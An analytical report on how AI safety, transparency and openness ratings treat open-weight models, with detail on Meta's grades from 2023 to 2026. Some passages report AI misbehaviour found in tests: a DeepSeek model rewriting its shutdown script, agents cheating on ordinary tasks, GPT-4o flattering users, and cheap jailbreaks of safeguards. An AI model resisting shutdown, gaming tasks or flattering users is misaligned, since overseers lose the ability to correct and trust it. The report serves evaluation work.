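### What the reviewers wrote

The reviewers could add comments to their grades, and the Future of Life Institute's published summaries draw on those comments. None of the six summaries from July 2026 mentions the release of weights. The institute's advice to each company doesn't mention weights either, even for the three with open flagship models. Under Current Harms, the reviewers' concerns included xAI's chatbot Grok producing sexualised images of children, lawsuits over suicides after conversations with chatbots, and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over child safety. The reviewers also discussed benchmark results and military contracts.

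The grades also suggest that the reviewers didn't treat an open flagship as disqualifying. Z.ai, whose flagship is open, got a C- in Current Harms, the same grade as Alibaba, whose flagship is closed. Meta and xAI also had closed flagships and got a D- and an F. On the written scale, a C means reasonable robustness and serious harms that are mostly under control. A reviewer who took the risk of fine-tuning very seriously could hardly have said that about a model that anyone can retrain. One reviewer may have marked Z.ai down heavily while the others graded it higher, but the individual grades are confidential, so this can't be checked.

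In the previous edition of the index, published in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to take frontier risks more seriously, "including a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights". It gave no such advice to DeepSeek or Z.ai. By July 2026, Meta's flagship model was closed and the institute no longer gave Meta this advice.

Meta's overall score rose between the two editions, but its grade in Current Harms, the domain that penalises open weights, fell from a D+ to a D-. The child safety verdict probably explains much of that fall, since the reviewers' only specific criticisms of Meta in the summary concern child safety and the company's sexualised companion chatbots. Losses elsewhere in the domain outweighed any gain Meta made on the fine-tuning indicator by keeping Muse Spark closed.

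### Benchmarks

An open flagship model can also affect a company's grade through indicators that aren't about model weights. Benchmarks are the most important of these, because they make up four of the nine indicators in Current Harms. With equal weighting, they would be worth up to 0.30 of a company's total.

- *HELM Safety*, from Stanford, combines five tests, including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and social bias.
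- *AIR-Bench*, also from Stanford, measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, using 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk.
- *TrustLLM* covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness.
- The Center for AI Safety's collection of six tests includes whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can hijack it when it works as an agent.

The table gives the average scores. Higher is better on the first three, and lower is better on the Center for AI Safety's tests.

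| Company | Flagship | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | closed | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | closed | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | closed | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI | closed | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | closed | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai | open | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
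| DeepSeek | open | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | open | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
| **Closed mean** | | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 47.6 |
| **Open mean** | | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 61.3 |

The open flagships did worse on average on all four benchmarks, and Mistral accounts for a lot of the difference. Without Mistral, the open models would be slightly ahead on AIR-Bench, where Z.ai had the highest score of any company, and about level on TrustLLM, but still behind on the other two. With three open models and five closed ones, it's hard to say whether openness contributed to the gap.

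Publishing a model's weights doesn't lower its safety benchmark scores. The tests use the model as the company trained it, so they don't capture what happens after someone fine-tunes a copy. They may slightly favor closed models, because when testers reach one through the company's service, any filters running there could block a harmful answer that the model itself would have given.

Open-weight and closed models share some weaknesses. One Center for AI Safety test measures whether a model refuses hazardous, expert-level virology questions. DeepSeek and Mistral got the worst possible score, 100, but the closed models from Google and Alibaba were barely better at 99.5. Anthropic scored 42.3, and xAI, which did badly almost everywhere else in the index, scored 43.9.

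In its summary, the institute calls benchmark performance the clearest dividing line in the domain and says Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse than the others. These two companies therefore probably lost more from their benchmark results than from releasing their weights. Meta is missing from the table because Muse Spark had no results on any of the four benchmarks, so the reviewers had to grade it on the other five indicators. Researchers can run an open model on a benchmark without asking anybody, which may be why all three open flagships had results.

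The institute warns against reading too much into these numbers. It describes benchmark performance as a floor and says its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the extent of harm. The harms it finds hard to measure include loss of independent thinking, concentration of power and effects on education.

### Incidents, military use and monitoring

The indicator on safety incidents covers publicly reported cases in which a company's products caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. It may favour open developers, because harm done with a downloaded model is hard to trace. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about thirty targets. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic could detect this because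 it runs the service. It banned the accounts, notified those affected and published a report, and the index included the incident in Anthropic's record.

If the group had used a downloaded model, the developer would probably never have found out. None of the incidents listed for the three companies with open flagships involved someone misusing a copy of the weights. DeepSeek left a database with more than a million records open to anyone online, a Chinese government agency said Z.ai had collected more personal information than users had agreed to, and hackers stole 450 of Mistral's code repositories. Misuse of downloaded weights has probably happened, but the indicator only covers incidents that someone has reported and linked to a particular company.

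Open-weight developers are at a disadvantage in responding to incidents. OpenAI told the institute that it can withdraw a model update everywhere at once, as it did in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users too much. A company whose flagship model is open can do this only on its own service. The institute still listed "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" as one of Z.ai's strengths, without mentioning that it could only help people using Z.ai's own products.

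An open release can make a company look more involved in military work than it is. Under military use, DeepSeek's entry lists a self-driving military vehicle from Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, and the use of DeepSeek's models in Chinese military hospitals. Norinco and the hospitals could have downloaded the models, so neither example shows that DeepSeek cooperated. A US official has claimed that DeepSeek gave the Chinese military access to more than its open models, which would be much stronger evidence of cooperation. The reviewers commented explicitly on military work only for Anthropic, so the military use entry probably had little effect on DeepSeek's grade.

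Watermarking, or marking AI output so that people can recognise it, is harder to enforce on open models. Google marks text by slightly altering which words its models choose, and a person running their own copy of a model could skip that step. The staff still gave all three Chinese companies a "Yes" for watermarking because Chinese law requires AI services to label what they generate. For DeepSeek and Z.ai, that credit covers their services but not necessarily the copies that people run elsewhere.

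The last indirect effect is on Safety Frameworks, where the reviewers consider whether a company controls access to its models and keeps monitoring them after release. A company can't do either for a model whose weights it has released. But companies got poor grades in this domain mostly because they had no framework. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have published none and got grades between D- and F. Alibaba keeps its flagship model closed, but its grade was no better than Z.ai's.

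Meta's framework shows that a company can plan for open releases and still be graded fairly well. Meta lists open release as one way it may deploy a model, and says its safeguards must withstand the attacks that are realistic for each type of deployment. For open weights, these include outsiders training the model further. Several of the protections Meta proposes against cyberattacks, such as rate limits, identity checks and monitoring for abuse, would work only on a service it controls. The reviewers criticised Meta for not disclosing thresholds, covering chemical and biological risks thinly and giving its board no power to stop a release. They still gave its framework a C-, the best grade outside the top three.

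## Other ratings, from openness scores to attack tests

At least eight other ratings cover AI developers or their models, and they treat released weights very differently. Some measure openness, but they rate a downloadable model poorly if its licence is restrictive and its training data secret. Ratings of companies' policies and promises give no credit for a release, and one gave Meta and IBM zero for protecting weights they had already published. Other ratings test how models behave. Open-weight models did worst in the newest of these comparisons, from December 2026, and the AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026 includes no open-weight models.

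### Ratings of openness

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its Openness Index on 1 December 2025. The index scores individual models, so a developer that releases some models and withholds others gets a separate result for each. It covers the weights, the pre-training data (the huge body of text from which a model first learns), the post-training data (the smaller, chosen sets of examples that turn it into an assistant) and the training method. For each of these, Artificial Analysis awards points based on whether outsiders can get it and what the licence lets them do with it. A higher total means a more open model.

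No model had a full score when the index launched. The highest, 89, went to OLMo, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its weights, training data and code under permissive licences. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 got 67 because Nvidia had released detailed training reports, software and two collections of data along with the weights. Open weights alone can leave a model with a low score. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, but Artificial Analysis noted that it disclosed very little else.

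Meta's Llama models are in a weaker position than gpt-oss under these rules. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and it prohibits certain uses for everyone. Llama therefore loses some credit on the weights, the one thing Meta does release. Meta has not published its training data, so Llama can gain little on the other three and can get a low openness score even though its weights are available to download.

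Artificial Analysis describes its openness index as a measure of degree, with no ideal score, and accepts that competition, safety and regulation can all be reasons to withhold something. The score describes what outsiders can get, so OLMo's 89 is not a safety rating.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It is a pass-or-fail test of whether a system is open source in the strict sense. The developer must release the weights, the code and an adequate account of the training data, and anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. When the Initiative checked existing models, OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Llama 2 had a restrictive licence and missing components. Mixtral had the same permissive licence as gpt-oss, but Mistral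 had released the weights without the training code or a proper account of the data.

Some critics think this definition is too lenient because a developer can meet it by describing its data without sharing it. The Initiative responds that some data, such as medical records, can't legally be shared, and that a stricter rule would exclude whole fields of research. Meta and Mistral fall well short of even the current definition.

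The European Open Source AI Index comes from a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands, led by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse. The group rates models on 14 features of openness, judging each as open, partly open or closed. Two cover the weights, one for the base model and one for the finished chat model. The others include the training data, the code, the licence, a description of the architecture and a published paper. In 2024 the group placed Llama near the bottom of its list. The group calls it "open-washing" when companies describe their models as open source to gain a good reputation without the disclosure. The open-source label also has legal value, because the European Union's AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risks.

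Openness and safety ratings can conflict over licence restrictions. Llama's licence forbids people to use the models to develop weapons, the sort of rule a safety rater would want to see. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, the rule is a defect, because users must be free to use the system for any purpose. A company that adds such a rule can therefore lower its openness rating without getting much credit for safety, because a licence is hard to enforce against anonymous users.

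### Ratings of policies and promises

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. According to Semafor, a company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 100% if the company has taken exemplary measures. The criteria include whether the company uses outside testers and whether it says how often it evaluates its models.

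SaferAI rates a company's framework, so releasing weights affects the score only through what the framework commits the company to. Meta's results suggest that releases did little harm to its score. In October 2024 Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score, but by July 2025 Meta had overtaken it, despite releasing the weights of Llama 4 in between. Meta had moved up because it now had a better framework document. SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that companies at first weren't even writing down their plans.

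Ratings of safety frameworks cannot cover companies that have none, which in June 2026 still included Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, even though Mistral and Z.ai had signed safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, too early to cover DeepSeek's first policy, a 12-page summary published on 3 December. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will require separate approvals for offering a model on its own service and for releasing the weights. A framework rater could credit this procedure without penalising openness, because a company that adopts it keeps the right to release its weights.

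AI Lab Watch was a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who says he worries that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek) on actions he thought would make catastrophe less likely. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

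Two of his categories are relevant to model weights. One covers whether a company is preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse of models offered through its own service. The other covers whether it is preparing to protect its weights and code, even from the best-equipped intelligence agencies, by the time AI greatly speeds up research. The table gives percentage scores for these and two other categories.

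| Company | Preventing misuse | Protecting weights and code | Sharing information on risks | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 | 3 | 35 | 14 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 5 | 13 | 26 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Meta and DeepSeek scored zero on protecting weights, but so did OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft. Stein-Perlman set the standard so high that the best score was 5%, which leaves little difference in score between companies that guard their weights moderately well and those that give them away. The misuse category mentions only models that companies offer through a service, so a company that relies entirely on downloads has nothing that could earn credit. However, the category applies only once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm, which would exempt a weak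 open model. Publishing weights doesn't explain the open developers' zeros on sharing information and planning, because a company that publishes a model can still report incidents and plan for dangerous capabilities.

In 2023, fifteen companies, including Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. Bommasani and Klyman from the Transparency Index team worked on the study, which borrows the index's method and, like the index, judges companies largely by their flagship models. Two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the decisions before discussion, compared with 89.4% in the latest Transparency Index.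 Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

In the third commitment, companies promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". This commitment is scored on three indicators: whether the company has security controls specifically for weights, runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and gives access to the weights only to people who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two out of three, Amazon and Google got one, and ten companies got none.

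Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI were among the ten, and the scorers judged all four on flagship models with published weights, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and IBM's Granite 3.0. The reasons given for the scores all concern missing evidence, not the release of weights. For Meta, the scorers found no statement about securing Llama's weights, and only a stated intention to set up a programme against insider threats. For Stability AI, they found nothing relevant.

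Still, the scorers could give a company full marks by default when a promise didn't apply to it. Anthropic got full marks for watermarking sound and images because its models don't produce either. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, got full marks for protecting weights because, as far as the scorers knew, it didn't develop leading models. No company got full marks by default because anyone could download its flagship model.

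Meta's 0% looks odder beside Microsoft's 67%. Microsoft's flagship for the study, Phi-4, also has published weights, and Microsoft got two of the three points for the controls it applies to its AI technology in general. The scores differed because Microsoft had described its security practices and Meta hadn't, not because one flagship was more accessible than the other.

A waiver would have added three indicators out of 30. Meta's total would have risen from 66.7% to 76.7%, level with Google, which placed third behind OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80.0%). Microsoft would also have reached 76.7% with a waiver for Phi-4, and IBM would have risen from 53.3% to 63.3%.

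Whether they deserved one is debatable. The commitment covers unreleased weights, and every open developer has some, at least for models it has yet to publish. On that reading, Meta's zero is fair, because a company that promises security should be able to say what it has done. But then the scorers should have judged each company's unreleased models rather than Phi-4 and Llama 3.3.

The study also reports its results inconsistently. The abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting weights, and the introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. But the results section gives an average of 22.9%, and the tables show Palantir at 100%. Palantir's score accounts for the whole difference, since the average is 16.7% if it scored zero and 22.9% if it scored 100%.

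Elsewhere in the study, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Stability AI helps others do safety research by releasing weights and documenting its data, but gave the company no point for advancing safety research. The Future of Life Institute's staff, by contrast, treated open weights as support for outside researchers. Meta had also argued that it kept its promise to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang's team counted this towards public reporting, and for information sharing accepted only what companies tell each other or governments in private.

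### Tests of how models behave

In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2 December 2026), Whitehead reported that the tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and that the open models fared worst.

The tracker is very probably the one on the website of Gray Swan, an AI security company. Whitehead's article is tagged "Zico Kolter", the name of a Carnegie Mellon professor who co-founded the company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* lists Kolter as an author. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models are among those Gray Swan tests.

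Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks. The company's researchers write the tests, keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and collect attacks from public competitions. Each report has a label showing whether the model's weights are open or closed. Two of the benchmarks, each covering 54 models, measure the chance that a single attack gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. Another, covering 20 models, measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's closed model Gemini 4 Neon got 5.7% for chemical weapons, 6.2% for biological weapons and 8.0% for cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra got 1.4% for chemical weapons.

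Being labelled open doesn't affect a model's score, so if open models do worse, it is because of how they behaved in the tests. What a worse score means depends on the test. An agent that cheats does so because of how its developer trained it, and keeping the weights secret wouldn't have made it more honest. In a test of safeguards, a closed model is also protected by its company's filters.

A test of a DeepSeek model shows how large that advantage can be. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, found in November 2026 that the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, the rate was 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. The relevant figure for a rating depends on how the model is used. A person using DeepSeek's service would see a rate closer to 12%, and a person running a downloaded copy without filters would see one closer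 to 40%. A closed model needs only one figure, because people outside the company can use it only with whatever filters the company has chosen.

Other tests from 2026 also found weak safeguards in leading open models, though with exceptions. The usual example is Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described an August evaluation in which the model was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability but far behind on safety. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, gave GLM-5.2 a capability score of 51.1%, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8, but a security score of 46.58, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.

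Grok 4.3, a closed model, had the lowest security score, 16.25, among the latest flagships that F5 Labs compared. F5 Labs also concluded that some open-weight models are closing the gap in security. A company can keep its weights private and still have poor safeguards, as xAI apparently did, so the average difference between open and closed models is little help in judging any one developer.

There is also some evidence that open developers can improve without closing their models. Concordia AI calculates a risk index for families of models, based on both their abilities and their safety. In *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the GPT and Claude families had low risk throughout the year covered. The DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families, all known mainly for open-weight models, had early spikes in risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, but these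 risks then fell. Grok's risk of escaping human control rose sharply.

Nearly all of these tests use models as their developers shipped them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* tested 23 open-weight and four closed models on harmful requests, and included two builds with their safeguards deliberately removed, alongside the standard versions, as a worst case. Each request was a single question, with no follow-up or attempt to get round a refusal, so the centre treats all its figures as lower bounds. For a downloadable model, the comparison with an altered build is probably more informative than a more precise refusal rate for the standard version, since an attacker can choose which of the two to run.

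### Why the AI Security Leaderboard has no open models

On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to defeat their safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks against each model and looked for any that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The cost is its estimate of what someone with the same tools would have to spend to find such an attack.

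| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a reliable attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |

For Grok 4.5, the price for cyberattacks alone was $24. FAR.AI warns that the prices measure how hard an attack is to find and are based on an attacker who makes little effort. An expert would do better, and a model that survived these attacks could still fail against others.

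All four models are closed. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in the full technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, that an attacker can interfere directly with an open-weight model as it runs, whereas a company that hosts its model can, and usually does, add defences beyond the model's own training. So the price for a closed model partly covers getting past those added defences, which a downloaded copy doesn't have.

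FAR.AI could add DeepSeek V4 by attacking the version on DeepSeek's own service and getting a price in the same way as for the others. That price would be accurate for the service but irrelevant to anyone with a copy of the weights, who has no reason to attack the safeguards through the service.

Alternatively, FAR.AI could estimate the cost of removing the safeguards from a downloaded copy, but only one person has to pay that cost. Once somebody shares an altered copy, other users pay only for the download and some hardware, so the removal cost per user falls towards zero as more people use it. People can share attacks on closed models too, but the company can then block the attack and ban the accounts that used it, which can raise the cost again. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known remedy, but this is true only if the developer can still change the model that people are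 using.

An attacker using a downloaded model also doesn't risk getting caught, because nobody is there to notice the attempts. By contrast, FAR.AI describes an attacker who tries several companies' models as being in a race, because somebody may notice the attempts.

The price of removing safeguards could become a meaningful measure for open models if developers made those safeguards tamper-resistant, because FAR.AI could then test how much removing them cost. The staff who gathered evidence for the AI Safety Index didn't credit any of the companies with such safeguards, so for now the price for most open models would be close to zero, whatever the developer had done. That figure would be accurate as a cost, but it would give a small, harmless model the same rating as a powerful one.

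Leaving open models out avoids this problem, but a reader could take the absence of Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba from the leaderboard as neutral. xAI has a bad result partly because it has a service that FAR.AI could test in this way.

### Each rating's rule on weights

The table orders the ratings roughly from those that reward an open release to those in which it is a disadvantage or disqualifies a model. It also includes the two main indices for comparison.

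| Rating | What it covers | Rule on weights | Results for open developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Openness Index | Openness of a model | Credit for releasing weights and for a permissive licence; data and methods also count | OLMo 89, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 67 |
| European Open Source AI Index | Openness of a model | Two of 14 features | Llama near the bottom in 2024 |
| Open Source Initiative's definition | Whether a model is open source | Release is necessary but not sufficient | OLMo passes; Llama 2 and Mixtral fail |
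| Transparency Index | Public information about a company's flagship | One point out of 100, and usually two to four more indirectly | IBM 95, Meta 31 (2025) |
| SaferAI | Written safety frameworks | No credit for release; it matters only through what the framework says | Meta ahead of Google DeepMind in July 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Actions to prevent catastrophe | Credit for protecting weights, none for publishing them | Meta and DeepSeek 0% on protecting weights |
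| Wang and colleagues | Promises to the White House | Three of 30 indicators on protecting weights, with no waiver for published ones | Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI 0% on those three |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices | One of 37 indicators counts against release, and two partly in favour | Z.ai D-, Mistral F (July 2026) |
| Gray Swan | Behaviour in safety tests | A label only; the tests are the same | Open models worst as agents, if this is the tracker reported in December 2026 |
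| FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard | Cost of defeating safeguards | Only closed models so far | None |

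## Meta's ratings from 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and December 2025, Meta fell from first of ten companies to ninth of thirteen in the Transparency Index. In the AI Safety Index, it rose from last of six in December 2024 to fourth of nine in July 2026. Releasing weights explains little of either change. The Stanford team judged Meta only on open-weight models, so its transparency score fell without any change in access to the weights. Meta had already made two thirds of its safety gain when it switched to a closed flagship model.

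| Edition | Index | Meta's flagship | Score | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Transparency | Llama 2, open | 54 | 1st of 10 |
| May 2024 | Transparency | Llama 2, open | 60 | Just above the mean of 58 |
| December 2024 | Safety | Llama 3 family, open | F (0.65) | Last of 6 |
| July 2025 | Safety | Llama 4, open | D (1.06) | 5th of 7 |
| December 2025 | Safety | Llama 4, open | D (1.10) | 6th of 8 |
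| December 2025 | Transparency | Llama 4, open | 31 | 9th of 13 |
| July 2026 | Safety | Muse Spark, closed | D+ (1.32) | 4th of 9 |

### Llama 2 in the first two editions

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a long technical paper on how it had trained and tested the model. The paper sorted the requests that Llama 2 should refuse into illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice, for example on medicine or law. In 2023 the Stanford team scored companies on what they had already published, so developers with thorough papers had an advantage. Meta scored highest, but with only a little over half the available points.

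The second edition used the same 100 indicators, and Meta's flagship was still Llama 2, so the six extra points probably came from what Meta added when it wrote its own report. Other companies added more. According to Wan and colleagues, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators that year. Meta still had 46 points left to gain, but its lead over the average company shrank from 17 points to two.

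### Llama 4 and the fall to 31

Meta's score then fell by 29 points in a single edition. It lost 8 points on what went into building the model, 13 on the model itself and 8 on how people use it. The table shows the indicator groups where Meta was furthest from the thirteen-company average in 2025.

| Group | Indicators | Meta's points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures trained into the model | 5 | 0 | 1.8 |
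| Usage data | 5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Risks | 5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Who uses the model, and for what | 7 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Rules for users | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Release process | 8 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Basic information about the model | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |

Publishing weights helps most in the last row, the only group in which Meta was well ahead. Meta also earned nothing in four smaller groups, which cover data processing, training methods, costs and organisation, and accountability. The average company earned four of the eleven points in those groups, which accounts for about two fifths of the gap between Meta and the mean.

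Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and several of the points it lost were for information that such a report would normally contain. Wan and colleagues found no equivalent of the Llama 2 paper's list of restricted behaviours. Meta also stopped disclosing the stages of training, their objectives and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data. In 2024 it reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but its 2025 answer left out the number of chips.

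The missing report can't fully explain Meta's score. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists Meta among the seven companies that submitted their own answers, so Meta could have supplied the missing facts there. IBM earned 95 points with the same form. Meta did disclose an estimate of its greenhouse gas emissions from training, 1,999 tons, which its largest American competitors did not.

The test had also changed, with 55 new indicators out of 100. One way to estimate how much this mattered is to look at the nine companies in both editions. Their scores changed as follows:

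| Company | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | +31 |
| Writer | +16 |
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | −9 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

The median change was a fall of six points. If the new test lowered Meta's score by the same amount, the other 23 points of its fall came from Meta disclosing less. That estimate is probably too high, because Meta had more points to lose under stricter rules than most developers. In 2024 it had earned 25 of the 33 points for the model itself, some of them under that edition's looser rules. Wan and colleagues name five disclosures that Meta made for Llama 2 and did not repeat for Llama 4, so the loss from reduced disclosure is between five and about 23 points. The upper half of that range seems more likely, since the five were only examples and Meta did not publish the main document in which it used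 to disclose such things.

Meta's business model may also have affected its ratings. Wan and colleagues classify Meta and Midjourney as the only two companies that served consumers without also selling direct access to their flagship models. Nobody was paying Meta to use Llama 4 through its own service, so it had few business customers asking what was in the model. People who downloaded the model could ask, but they had no contract they could threaten to cancel.

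By the end of 2025, Meta's results resembled those of less transparent companies more than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta got the same result as Anthropic on 65 of the 100 indicators and as OpenAI on 66, but it matched xAI and Alibaba on 75 each. Low scorers match each other partly because they share so many zeros, but Meta's disclosures clearly no longer resembled those it made when it led the first edition.

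### From an F to a D with open weights

Meta promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, but it had not done so when the safety panel gave it an F that December. It published the *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025 and released the weights of Llama 4 in April. In July, its safety score rose by 0.41 to 1.06. This was its largest gain in any edition, and it came while Meta was still releasing the weights of its best models.

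The institute had also revised its indicators, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much of the gain came from the framework. But having a framework counted for a lot, since Safety Frameworks makes up a sixth of the total.

The 2025 framework covers catastrophes from cyberattacks and from chemical or biological weapons. For each kind, Meta describes threat scenarios, which are specific ways in which someone might use a model to cause the catastrophe. It then assigns the model to one of three levels:

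- *Moderate*: the model gives no significant help with any threat scenario. Meta may release it, with precautions suited to the kind of release.
- *High*: the model gives significant help but wouldn't enable anyone to carry out a scenario. Meta keeps it inside the company until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- *Critical*: the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario, and Meta can't reduce that risk for the release it has in mind. Meta stops developing it.

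Meta has no separate, stricter level for open weights. It assesses risk under the type of release it plans, so the same model could be rated moderate behind a company's filters and high as a download. This approach is reasonable if the tests are realistic, but it depends on Meta's own judgement of what outsiders could do with the files. Because the definition of critical includes the word "uniquely", Meta could also argue that its model isn't critical if a rival's model already made the same attack possible.

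Meta's score rose only slightly in the December 2025 edition, from 1.06 to 1.10, but the company fell to sixth place because Z.ai overtook it. That month both indices placed Meta in the lower half of the companies they rated.

### Muse Spark

By June 2026, when the safety panel received its next batch of evidence, Meta's flagship was Muse Spark, a closed model. Unlike Llama 4, it came with a long report on safety testing, which the Future of Life Institute summarised for the reviewers.

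Muse Spark reached the high risk level for chemical and biological weapons when Meta tested it without safeguards. It did well enough on advanced scientific tasks that Meta couldn't rule out that it would substantially help someone with one of the threat scenarios. Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and it released the same version it had tested. Meta rated the risk from cyberattacks as moderate. It rated the risk of losing control of the model as moderate or lower because Muse Spark was still too limited for long, creative research work.

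The tests were fairly serious by the standards of companies outside the top three. Meta used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without trained refusals, so that refusals wouldn't hide dangerous abilities. In some hacking exercises it gave the model up to 30 attempts. It ran the most sensitive chemical and biological tests on an isolated cluster without external tools, and said those results were a lower bound on the model's abilities. A lower bound isn't reassuring here, because a real attacker would have the tools.

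Meta also named eight outside organisations that had worked on the testing, including Apollo Research on deception and loss of control, Irregular on cyberattacks and SecureBio on biological risks. A year earlier, Meta had not told the Transparency Index whom it paid to evaluate risks. The outside organisations finished testing before Meta started using the model widely inside the company, whereas OpenAI's outside testers finished after broad internal use had begun.

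There are reasons to discount it somewhat. The institute found no information on whether Meta's testers were financially independent or free to publish. One of the eight testers was Scale AI, in which Meta is a major investor. Meta reported no trials measuring how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, though none of the nine companies ran such a trial on its rated flagship model.

The institute also contradicts itself about Meta's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults. In its summary, it lists the bounty as a strength and says it covers "catastrophic risk factors", but the evidence it gave the reviewers describes a scheme restricted to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. Meta had not updated that scheme since releasing Muse Spark.

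The reviewers' grades and comments on Meta were as follows.

| Domain | Grade | Credit | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D+ | More internal and external testing | No tests of whether the model can manipulate people |
| Current Harms | D- | None mentioned | Child safety, and sexualised companion chatbots |
| Safety Frameworks | C- | "Strong threat modeling" | Undisclosed thresholds and weak oversight |
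| Existential Safety | F | Has begun to engage with extreme risks | Provisions on loss of control "entirely inadequate", like its competitors' plans |
| Governance and Accountability | D+ | A reasonable whistleblowing policy | Enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent |
| Information Sharing | D+ | A change of attitude after a reshuffle of its leaders | A "weak disclosure record" and hostility to safety regulation |

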